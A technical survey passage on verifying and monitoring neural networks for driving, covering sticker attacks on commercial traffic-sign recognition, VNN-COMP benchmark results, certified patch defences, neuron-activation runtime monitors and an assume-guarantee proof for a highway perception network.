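In another benchmark, the verifier has to search only five dimensions, whatever the size of the image. The network generates an image of a road scene with a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for variations in the surroundings, and then estimates the distance from that image. Ladner and colleagues describe versions with images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. A proof covers only scenes that the network can generate, so its value on the road depends on how closely those scenes resemble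 real ones.

The driving task closest in size to what Kaulen and colleagues verified is classifying a traffic sign that another program has already cropped from the frame. The traffic-sign networks in the competition take images between 30 and 64 pixels wide.

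## Traffic-sign recognition under attack

An attacker can try to mislead a car's camera by sticking something on a traffic sign. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a research network classified it as a speed limit sign. They also made object detectors, networks that find objects in a full camera frame, miss the sign.

There are two kinds of attack. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there. Attackers usually hide a sign with stickers and create a false one with a printed poster the size of a whole sign.

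*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier works that demonstrated attacks on sign recognition with real stickers or posters. Only two of the six tested commercial cars, and each tested a single car model. Yet at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer camera-based sign recognition.

### The attacks on commercial cars

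Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four unnamed commercial car models. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Car makers keep their networks secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using public research networks and then checked whether they also worked on the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, research network and car.

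The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers' versions worked well on research networks. Their version of the 2018 attack succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, and their versions of two later attacks did at least as well as the originals.

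The 6.67% figure poorly reflects the risk to any one driver, because the attack always worked on the affected sign and car. In one of these cases, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% when the attack was used on an unfamiliar network. Tests on research networks therefore overstated the danger for most of the cars and understated it for at least one.

### Why remembering a sign changes the odds

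Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from how the cars store what they detect. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for under three seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so a tracker would drop a sign last detected 60 metres away before the car reached it. The commercial systems appeared to store the sign's type and position until the car had passed it.

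To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. An appearing attack needs to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ and P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success at one moment | Moments | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
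| 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 59.0% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 20 | 12.2% | over 99.9% |

The gap in the second row is about 94 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues also find in their analysis that the gap can be this large. The moments are not actually independent, because consecutive frames look alike and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If an attack works in either all frames or none, the chance of hiding the sign stays at p regardless of the number of frames, which is how a hiding attack can still be fully reliable on some cars. For the same p, hiding is never easier than appearing, since an attack that works at every moment also works at least once.

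Wang and colleagues then rescored earlier attacks, assuming that the car stores its detections. Some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% now succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the network. One design feature that had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about one.

Their explanation is still an inference, because they could not see inside the system. The stickers may also have failed because the cars' networks differ from the research networks, and the road tests alone cannot separate the two causes. Storing a sign's position also creates a safety risk, because the system keeps a false sign until the car has driven past, even if it detected the sign only for an instant.

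### A benchmark on which no tool proved anything

None of this involves a proof. The closest formal counterpart is the traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara in Romania built it from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs of German signs in 43 classes. Ladner and colleagues give the accuracy of its three networks on the German photographs and on Belgian and Chinese ones:

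| Image size | Weights | German | Belgian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.54% | – | – |

The foreign photographs include only classes that also exist in the German data, 23 for Belgium and 15 for China. The largest network still loses 8 points on Belgian signs and 15 points on Chinese signs. Proofs about small pixel changes to German photographs would not have revealed this drop.

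The networks are binarised, meaning nearly all their weights are +1 or −1, which makes them suitable for small, low-power computers. The largest network's binary weights take up about 0.22 megabytes, compared with 7.1 megabytes if they were stored as 32-bit numbers.

For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan drew three test photographs at random and asked for a proof of local robustness around each one, with ε of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels out of 255. That makes 45 tasks, with 480 seconds for each. The table combines the 2026 results with those from 2025, which Kaulen and colleagues reported:

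| Year | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

None of the other ten tools in the 2026 competition solved any tasks. The organisers had tightened the rules for counterexamples, and the photographs may have been different, so the fall from 43 to 36 doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN got worse.

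Most of these failures to prove robustness reflect real errors by the networks. Each refuted task comes with an actual image that the network misclassifies, so a better verifier could not prove those 36 tasks. The networks did especially badly in 2025. Nine of the 45 tasks use ε = 1, and since α,β-CROWN left only two tasks undecided, it must have refuted at least seven of those nine. In most of the nine, then, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level was enough to produce a wrong answer. A few of the photographs may have been misclassified before any change, but the networks' stated accuracies imply an expected rate below one in nine.

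The benchmark apparently did not use robust training, since its description mentions 30 epochs of training but no adversarial or certified method. The best certified CIFAR-10 network in the previous section was provably robust on 66% of test photographs at ε = 2/255, twice the smallest change used here. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the traffic-sign results show only what a verifier finds without robust training, not that sign classifiers in general can't be proven robust.

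### Why binarised networks are hard for most tools

Between layers, these networks use a sign function, which outputs +1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one. Many verifiers were designed for ReLU instead. For example, Ladner and colleagues describe two of the 2026 entrants, Bright and nnenum, as tools for ReLU networks.

The sign function also makes interval bounds loose. If a sign unit's input range crosses zero, the unit could output either −1 or +1, so interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−1, +1]. For inputs between −0.001 and 0.001, that range is 2 wide, while ReLU's is only 0.001. A very small ε can therefore create large uncertainty, and the next layer adds up the uncertainty from many units.

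Straight bounding lines don't help much. A line that stays above the sign function on that tiny range can be flat at +1, which discards all information about the input. Otherwise it has to rise from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.001, and its slope of 2,000 magnifies any error in the input 2,000 times.

Branch and bound removes the uncertainty in a unit, because the output is constant once the verifier has fixed the sign of the input. But when many units are undecided, there are again far too many combinations to check.

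Searching for counterexamples is difficult too. PGD relies on the slope of the loss, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so it gives PGD no direction to follow. The simple PGD-based tool that Kaulen entered in 2026 found 35 counterexamples on the TinyImageNet benchmark, where the best tool found 39, but none on the traffic signs. This fits the explanation, although a software incompatibility could have had the same result. Anyone who tested the traffic-sign networks with plain PGD alone might have concluded that they were robust.

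### Stickers lie outside the pixel bound

Even if a verifier proved all 45 tasks, the proofs would not cover a sticker. The benchmark allows each pixel value to change by at most 15 levels, while a black sticker on white lettering changes some values by 255 and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Raising this limit, ε, to 255 would cover the sticker, but it would also cover every other possible image, and no useful classifier gives the same answer to all of them.

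A perturbation set for stickers has a different shape. For a region R of the image, it is

P(x₀, R) = { x : xᵢ = x₀,ᵢ outside R, and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 inside R }.

A 10 by 10 pixel sticker covers only 2.4% of a 64 by 64 image, but it can sit in 3,025 positions, and a proof has to hold for all of them. Bound propagation can handle each position in principle, but the pixels under the sticker range from black to white, which leaves many units undecided even in a ReLU network.

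Input sets with very few dimensions are much easier to verify. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, named after the Chinese traffic-sign collection CCTSDB, has a small detection network and lets only two input numbers vary. In 2026 four tools settled all 39 of its tasks, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. But two numbers can describe a disturbance only if most of it is fixed in advance, and an attacker who can print any pattern has hundreds of values to choose.

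The benchmark also tests a different part of the system from the one Wang and colleagues attacked. Its networks only classify cropped signs. In a hiding attack, the detector never finds the sign, so there is nothing to crop and a proof about the classifier does not apply.

### Certified defences against patches

Some defences can guarantee that a sticker of limited size won't change the classification. One approach classifies the image many times, each time from a single narrow vertical strip, and chooses the class with the most votes. If the image is 64 pixels wide and a 4-pixel-wide strip starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge, there are 64 votes. A sticker m pixels wide can touch at most m + 4 − 1 strips, so a 10-pixel sticker can affect at most 13 votes. Each affected vote can reduce the winning class's lead by at most two, by moving to its closest rival. If the lead is more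 than 26 votes, no sticker up to 10 pixels wide can change the result, whatever its pattern or position.

The guarantee holds if "stop" gets 50 votes and the runner-up gets 10, a lead of 40, but not if the votes are 40 to 20, even though the answer may still be right. The guarantee depends only on counting votes, so it works for networks of any size, including binarised ones. However, each image requires 64 runs of the network, and a strip 4 pixels wide often shows too little of a sign to identify it.

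Another approach moves a mask across the image so that at least one position hides the sticker completely. If the network classifies a photograph correctly under every pair of mask positions, a suitable voting rule will recover the right answer whatever the sticker looks like. This keeps most of the sign visible, but claiming the guarantee for a photograph requires checking every pair, and 36 mask positions make 630 pairs.

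Both guarantees depend on an assumed sticker size, and the basic versions assume a single sticker, whereas Eykholt and colleagues used several. A poster that covers the whole sign defeats any defence of this kind, because no part of the original image is left to classify. Voting over parts of a cropped sign also doesn't help if the detector missed the sign.

### What other frames and a map can add

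Neither the commercial study nor the benchmark includes a runtime monitor, although researchers have tried one that tracks a network's internal activity as it processes GTSRB signs. Simpler checks can compare the detected sign with other evidence.

A system can compare frames and accept a sign only after several detections. This makes it harder for an attacker to create a false sign but easier to hide a real one. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments, accepting a sign after one detection gives the attacker a 3.1% chance of hiding a real sign and a 96.9% chance of creating a false one. If the system requires three detections out of five, both chances become 50%. Engineers have to decide which error is worse, and the answer may differ between a stop sign and a speed limit. More frames also help less than this calculation suggests, because the same sticker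 is present in all of them and the outcomes are therefore not independent.

A car can check the camera's output against a map, which a sticker on a sign cannot alter. If the map records a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, or the camera reports a sign that the map lacks, the system can raise an alarm or slow down. This check needs no access to the network and works equally well against stickers and posters. It fails for temporary signs at roadworks and for signs that have changed since the last map update. Attacks are rare, so nearly all disagreements would probably come from such changes or from ordinary recognition errors. The car cannot resolve every disagreement by trusting the map, because it would then ignore new stop signs, and the check is useless if the car always trusts the camera.

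## Monitoring neuron activations in a driving network

Checking a sign against other frames or a map uses only the network's output. A monitor can also check the network's internal activity and raise an alarm when it is unlike anything that occurred during training. Chih-Hong Cheng developed such monitors with colleagues at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, and Denso, a Japanese car-parts maker. They first tried the monitors on digits and traffic signs, and Cheng later used one on a vehicle on a laboratory race track. He doesn't mention robust training of the race-track network, and he used bound propagation only to build the monitor, not to prove anything about the driving.

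### Recording which neurons are on

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a positive number, so it is either off or on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use this to reduce the state of a layer to a string of bits. They choose a layer close to the output, where neurons generally respond to high-level features of the image. After training, they run all the training images through the network again. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, they add the layer's bit string to a set for that class.

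Suppose the network classifies a new image as a stop sign while the car is driving. The monitor looks up the layer's bit string in the stop-sign set and raises an alarm if the string isn't there.

Requiring an exact match would cause too many alarms, because a layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns and a training set has perhaps 60,000 images. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ bits (a Hamming distance of at most γ). If the recorded pattern is 001, setting γ to 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each recorded pattern makes the monitor accept 821 patterns, including itself.

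A binary decision diagram stores these sets compactly as a graph of tests on single bits, in which patterns share their common parts. Looking up a pattern takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The program can also easily enlarge the set by removing the tests on a bit, which lets that bit take either value.

The graph can become too large as the number of bits grows, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 bits. For wider layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the decision. They compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each neuron's output and keep the neurons with a large gradient, positive or negative. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class score.

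They tested a digit classifier, monitoring all 40 neurons in one layer, and a classifier for German traffic signs (GTSRB). For the second classifier, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

| Network | γ | Images that raised an alarm | Share of alarms where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
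| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Alarms become rarer and more informative as γ grows, but the table leaves out the errors that the monitor misses. For the digits, the network's error rate of 1.19% gives 119 errors on 10,000 images. The monitor catches 82 of them with γ = 0, 44 with γ = 1 and 19 with γ = 2. Raising γ from 0 to 2 cuts false alarms from 684 to 41, but the monitor then misses about five errors in six.

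The stop-sign monitor appears to do much better. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, with 79 alarms at γ = 0 (8 of them for images the network misclassified) and 11 alarms at γ = 3 (6 of them for misclassified images). On those counts, raising γ removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and missed only two of the eight errors caught at γ = 0. But eight errors are very few to judge a monitor by, and Cheng and colleagues propose choosing γ on the same kind of validation images they use to report results.

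They stress that an alarm always means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within γ bits of the new one. They expect this certainty to make the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. An alarm doesn't mean the network is wrong, since nearly half the stop-sign alarms at γ = 3 were for images it classified correctly. They also tried the monitor on a network that picks out the vehicle directly ahead on a highway, but report no figures for that test.

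### Storing ranges instead of patterns

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron's output never exceeded 1 in training and then reaches 50, the neuron still counts as on. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) therefore stores the smallest and largest value each neuron took in training. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range.

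A box has a different weakness, because it checks each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons were never on together in training. An on-off monitor with γ = 0 raises an alarm when both are on, but a single box accepts the input as long as each value is within its own range. To reduce this problem, Henzinger and colleagues divide the training images of each class into clusters and build a box for each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside any box for the predicted class.

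Storing a box for d neurons takes 2d numbers, however many training images there are, and checking it takes two comparisons per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues ran their monitor on 12,630 traffic-sign images in 9.2 seconds on a laptop, or 0.7 milliseconds per image, so it could easily keep up with a camera. But they ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes when they tried to build a binary decision diagram for all 84 neurons of the sign network's layer.

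More precise shapes did not justify their extra computing time. On the digits, boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar inputs than octagons (boxes with extra diagonal limits) on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chooses boxes, after a preliminary look at other shapes and how much computation they need.

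The main tests by Henzinger and colleagues measured something different from the 2018 study. They trained a network on some of a dataset's classes and then showed it images from all of them, so the left-out classes were unfamiliar. The traffic signs were difficult because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to stabilize, so they widened those boxes by 10%. In a digit test with five known classes, widening by 9% was enough to remove all the false alarms.

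### Widening the monitor by a calculated amount

Cheng had the same shortage of data on the race track. His network took camera images and returned waypoints, the positions the vehicle should drive through. The training images were enough for that task but not for the monitor, which could raise false alarms when the daylight changed slightly. He considers a 1% false alarm rate unacceptable for driving.

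A fixed percentage or a choice of γ widens the monitor without any account of what a small change in the image does to the neurons. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculates that effect:

1. Choose the layer to monitor and an earlier point at which to apply the disturbance. The earlier point can be the image itself or the output of an earlier layer.
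2. For each training image, compute the values at the earlier point and let each of them vary by up to Δ.
3. Pass these ranges through the remaining layers by interval arithmetic. This gives a lowest value l and a highest value u for each monitored neuron.
4. Extend the neuron's stored range to include everything from l to u.

In the last step, an on-off monitor instead records 1 if l is above the neuron's threshold and 0 if u is at or below it. If the range from l to u crosses the threshold, the monitor accepts both values. All this work happens before the vehicle drives, so it doesn't slow the check on the road.

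The construction comes with a lemma. Write G(v) for the values at the earlier point when the input is v. If the monitor raises an alarm on v, then no training input t satisfies

|G(v)ⱼ − G(t)ⱼ| ≤ Δ for every j.

The monitor never raises an alarm on an input within Δ of a training image at that point. Interval arithmetic is sound, so the stored range includes every value such an input could produce.

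On the race track, the best ordinary monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%, and the robust version reduced it to 0.125%. At 30 camera frames a second, this means one false alarm every 27 seconds on average instead of every 5. Cheng also staged scenes that were missing from the training data: darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. He says the detection rate for these stayed roughly the same but gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many detections, if any, the robust version lost. He also reports that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

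### What a wider box misses

The two-input network from the first section shows why detections are at risk. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Suppose the training inputs are (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.1). The hidden values are then (0.4, 0.8), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.7), so the ordinary box allows h₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 and h₂ from 0.7 to 0.9.

If each input can vary by Δ = 0.05, each hidden value can move by up to 0.1, and the robust box allows h₁ from 0.3 to 0.6 and h₂ from 0.6 to 1.0.

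| New input | h₁, h₂ | Ordinary box | Robust box |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.58, 0.22), slightly different light | 0.36, 0.80 | Alarm | No alarm |
| (0.78, 0.20), unfamiliar | 0.58, 0.98 | Alarm | No alarm |
| (0.90, 0.10), very unfamiliar | 0.80, 1.00 | Alarm | Alarm |

The first input lies within Δ of a training input, so the lemma rules out an alarm. The second is 0.08 away from the nearest training input. The lemma doesn't require the monitor to accept this input, but the monitor does because the input falls inside the wider box. The added volume grows quickly with the number of neurons. In a layer of 84 neurons, widening every range by 10% multiplies the volume of the box by about 3,000. Real activations don't spread evenly through the box, so misses won't rise in proportion, but measuring the increase requires a test on unfamiliar scenes.

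The lemma also implies that the monitor can miss an attack. If the disturbance applies to the image itself, an attacker could change a training image by less than Δ at every pixel and make the vehicle steer wrongly. The monitor is then guaranteed not to raise an alarm, because the construction keeps a single set for all the training data. Suppressing alarms within Δ is safe only if the network itself behaves correctly within Δ, which robust training aims for and a verifier can sometimes prove. A proof can also depend on a monitor. The proof for the highway network in the next section holds only while a monitor finds the activations inside a box.

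Robust training might help the monitor in another way. Interval bounds grow looser with each layer, so starting from the input image could produce very wide boxes in an ordinary deep network. Starting from a later layer avoids most of this loosening, but Δ then limits changes in the network's features instead of the image. Networks trained with interval bounds tend to have tight intervals, so the same Δ should give narrower boxes. This is a prediction, and Cheng leaves training networks to be easier to monitor for future work.

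### Three kinds of monitor on the same images

In the runway test from the first section, Dario and colleagues compare detection rates and kinds of monitor, which the race-track test does not do. Their figures may not carry over to roads. One monitor checks operating conditions by comparing the aircraft's position and angles with the limits of a normal landing approach. Another checks for unfamiliar inputs by measuring each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. A box monitor checks the network's behaviour using the values just before the output.

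They report three measures, each as a share of all images: errors that raise an alarm (*safety gain*), undetected errors (*residual hazard*) and correct answers that the monitor rejects (*availability cost*). The last column here can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
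| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network behaviour (box) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The natural baseline is rejecting images at random. The network is wrong on 20.2% of the images, so about 20.2% of randomly rejected images would be errors. The monitors of operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs do barely better than this. Only the box monitor is clearly better than chance, and it still misses four errors in five. Dario and colleagues present the monitors as complementary because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But rejecting the same number of images at random would have produced a safety gain of 8.2%, not far below the combined monitors' 9.7%.

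This comparison slightly undervalues the monitor of operating conditions, which is meant to keep the system within the limits its designers set, whether or not the network would work outside them.

The ranking changed on degraded images. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught nearly all of these errors, but also rejected 94% of the images on which the network was right. The box monitor caught little more than a quarter of the errors. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. One likely reason is that the box monitor checks the features of runways the network has detected, so it may have nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

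### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The fog result illustrates an objection that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make to much of the research on monitors. They argue that a monitor's purpose is to catch wrong answers, so researchers should measure it by how many it catches. Testing whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute, because unfamiliar inputs and errors only partly overlap. It is also unclear how much an input must change before it counts as unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10 photographs, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 55.2% when they tripled it.

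Their figures show that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can be poor at detecting the network's errors. On the 10,000 original test photographs and the same 10,000 at triple brightness, such a detector would raise an alarm on every brightened photograph and no others. The network makes 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened ones, so the detector would catch 88% of all errors but miss all 630 on the originals. Of its 10,000 alarms, 5,520 would be false.

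Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of this kind in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detectors typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. They missed more when the images were degraded or came from an adversarial attack. The real monitors also ranked differently depending on the test. For example, a box monitor caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

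It is worth leaving misclassified training images out when building a monitor, as Cheng and Henzinger both did. Guérin and colleagues later found that this raised the share of errors caught by a simple box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were genuine.

There is still a case for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a correct answer on a strange image may be luck and engineers can count errors only on labelled images. These are reasons to include unfamiliar scenes in the tests, as Guérin and colleagues also recommend, but not to credit a monitor for rejecting scenes the network handles well.

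### Detectors trained with certified bounds

An attacker can also target the detector. Many detectors treat low confidence, the probability the network gives to its top class, as a sign of an unfamiliar input. An attacker can slightly alter an unfamiliar image to raise the network's confidence.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bounds to limit this. They train a classifier on familiar images in the usual way and add a penalty based on the highest confidence that the intervals allow anywhere within ε of an unfamiliar image. The unfamiliar images come from a collection of 50 million small photographs. If U(k, l) is an upper bound on the lead of class k over class l, then the confidence in class k is at most

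1 / Σₗ exp(−U(k, l)),

where the sum includes k itself, with U(k, k) = 0. For ten classes, if no class can lead any other by more than 1, the confidence can't exceed 23%. If leads of up to 5 are possible, the limit is 94%, which is useless.

AUC measures detection as the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50%. The guaranteed AUC is the AUC when every unfamiliar image's confidence is at its upper limit. In this table, ε is 0.01, the familiar images are from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones are from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes.

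| Training | Accuracy | AUC | AUC under attack | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0 |
| Low confidence on unfamiliar images | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0 |
| Same, with adversarial training | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0 |
| Bounds on 80% of unfamiliar images | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| Bounds on all unfamiliar images | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

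Certified training barely reduces accuracy here, because the bounds apply only to unfamiliar images. For the same reason, it does not protect familiar images from attack. It also worsens detection on unaltered images, where full use of the bounds reduces the AUC from 84.3% to 70.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this drop to the training collection, which contains some pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. Training can guarantee low confidence on those pictures only by making the network less confident on familiar images too.

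A network trained on photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the other collections, had a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images and an accuracy of 96.3%. Road scenes are probably closer to the harder case, since an unfamiliar street looks much like a familiar one. These detectors use confidence, so the results don't establish how certified training would affect a box monitor.

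Interval bounds also restricted the design to fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, remove this restriction by training two networks. One is an ordinary classifier of any size. The other is a small certified network that estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. For K classes, the combined probability of class y is

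p(y) = q · p_classifier(y) + (1 − q)/K.

If q is near zero, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, whatever the classifier returns. Since the classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, the combined confidence is at most q_max(K − 1)/K + 1/K, where q_max is the highest q that the bounds allow near the image. With the 43 German sign classes and q_max = 0.2, an attacker with complete control over the classifier's output could raise the confidence to 22% at most.

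The certificate is useful only when q_max is low, and training can encourage this only on the unfamiliar images in the collection. For a new kind of road scene, the small network may wrongly return a high q. The bound still holds, but it is too high to rule out a confident wrong answer.

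## A highway perception network proved safe under a monitored assumption

One safety property for a driving network is that it never steers far left on a road that bends right. A local robustness proof can't establish this because it covers only small changes to a single image, and the property must hold for every image of such a road, in any weather and traffic. Nobody can write down that set of images as conditions on pixel values.

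If engineers instead let every pixel take any value, the set of allowed images is easy to define and includes all road images, but the verifier always finds counterexamples that no camera on a road would record, such as images without any texture. Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), along with a way to avoid it that they tried on a highway network developed by Audi.

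The network uses direct perception to compute the car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image without first identifying lanes and vehicles. It is a backup for a conventional system that does identify them. The study combines a proof with a runtime monitor but describes no robust training.

### From road images to a late layer

The method has five steps:

1. Cut the network at a late layer. The layers before the cut turn the image into a short list of numbers, and the layers after it turn those numbers into a waypoint.
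2. Run the training images through the network and enclose all the values that occur at the cut in a set S. The simplest choice is a box, as in the previous section.
3. Label images by whether the road bends right, and train a small network, the recogniser, to detect the bend from the values at the cut.
4. Ask a verifier whether any point in S makes the recogniser answer yes while the layers after the cut return a dangerous waypoint.
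5. In the car, check that each frame's values at the cut lie in S, and raise an alarm if they don't.

The recogniser is used in place of a written definition, which nobody could produce. It is also a network, so the verifier can analyse it together with the layers after the cut.

The verifier ignores everything before the cut, including most of the network's neurons, which can number in the millions. This is sound because every image produces some list of values at the cut. If no list in S leads to a dangerous waypoint, then no image whose values lie in S does either. In the Audi network, the late layers consist of ReLUs and batch normalisation, which after training only rescales and shifts each value. Linear inequalities define the dangerous outputs. An exact solver can therefore check whether any list in S leads to a dangerous waypoint, using one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could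 be on or off.

Engineers could also compute S by bound propagation from the full range of pixel values. This set would contain the values produced by every possible image, so the proof would need no monitor, but the set is often too loose for the proof to succeed. A set built from training images is tighter, but a new image may produce values outside it.

### What the proof covers

Write z(x) for the values at the cut when the input is image x, h for the recogniser, g for the layers after the cut, and D for the set of dangerous outputs. The verifier proves that

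for every n in S, if h(n) = 1, then g(n) is not in D.

The network's output for an image x is therefore not dangerous if the road in x bends right, the recogniser detects the bend, and z(x) lies in S.

This is a form of *assume-guarantee* reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the simplest version, in which one component has the desired property if an assumption holds, and another component guarantees the assumption. In the highway system, nothing guarantees that the values stay in S. The monitor only detects when they don't, and the proof doesn't apply to those frames.

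The recogniser can also miss a bend. Zheng and colleagues warn that an error in translating between two representations can have the right format and still invalidate the reasoning that follows, and a missed bend is such an error. Let γ be the probability that a frame shows a right bend and the recogniser misses it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network's output is safe on every training image where the recogniser misses a bend.

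The correction follows from the proof. Inside S, a dangerous output can't occur on a bend that the recogniser detects. Outside S, the monitor raises an alarm. Therefore

P(right bend, dangerous output, no alarm) ≤ γ.

If the recogniser classifies a straight road as a bend, the guarantee is unaffected, but the verifier has more cases to check, which can make the proof harder.

γ can be small even when the recogniser is poor, because γ is a share of all frames. Suppose 2% of frames show a right bend and the recogniser misses one bend in ten. Then γ is 0.2% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%, but it does not cover 10% of the bends. A network could steer far left on all of those missed bends and still satisfy the bound.

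Measuring γ also takes many labelled frames. If testers check 3,000 independent frames and find no missed bend, they can claim with 95% confidence only that γ is below about 0.1%. If 2% of frames contain bends, the recogniser could still miss about 5% of those bends. Consecutive frames from one drive are far from independent, so testers would need more of them to support the same claim.

A more serious concern is that the recogniser and the steering output depend on the same values. If the earlier layers fail to register a bend, the recogniser will probably miss it, and the network may steer wrongly for the same reason. The proof excludes frames where this happens, although they are probably among the most dangerous. It shows only that the late layers respond sensibly to bends that the earlier layers have registered.

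### Why a wider set can defeat the proof

Suppose the cut layer has two neurons with values n₁ and n₂. The layers after the cut compute a steering value s = 2n₁ − n₂, where negative values mean left and values of −0.2 or below mean far left. The recogniser detects a right bend whenever n₁ is at least 0.4. In the training data, n₁ ranged from 0 to 1 and n₂ from 0 to 0.8.

On a detected bend, s is lowest when n₁ is as small as possible and n₂ as large as possible. That gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, which is above −0.2, so the proof succeeds. Now suppose engineers raise the limit on n₂ to 1.2 to reduce false alarms:

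| Monitored set | Lowest s on a detected bend | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| n₂ up to 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | Succeeds |
| n₂ up to 1.2 | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | Fails |
| n₂ up to 1.2, and n₂ − n₁ at most 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | Succeeds |

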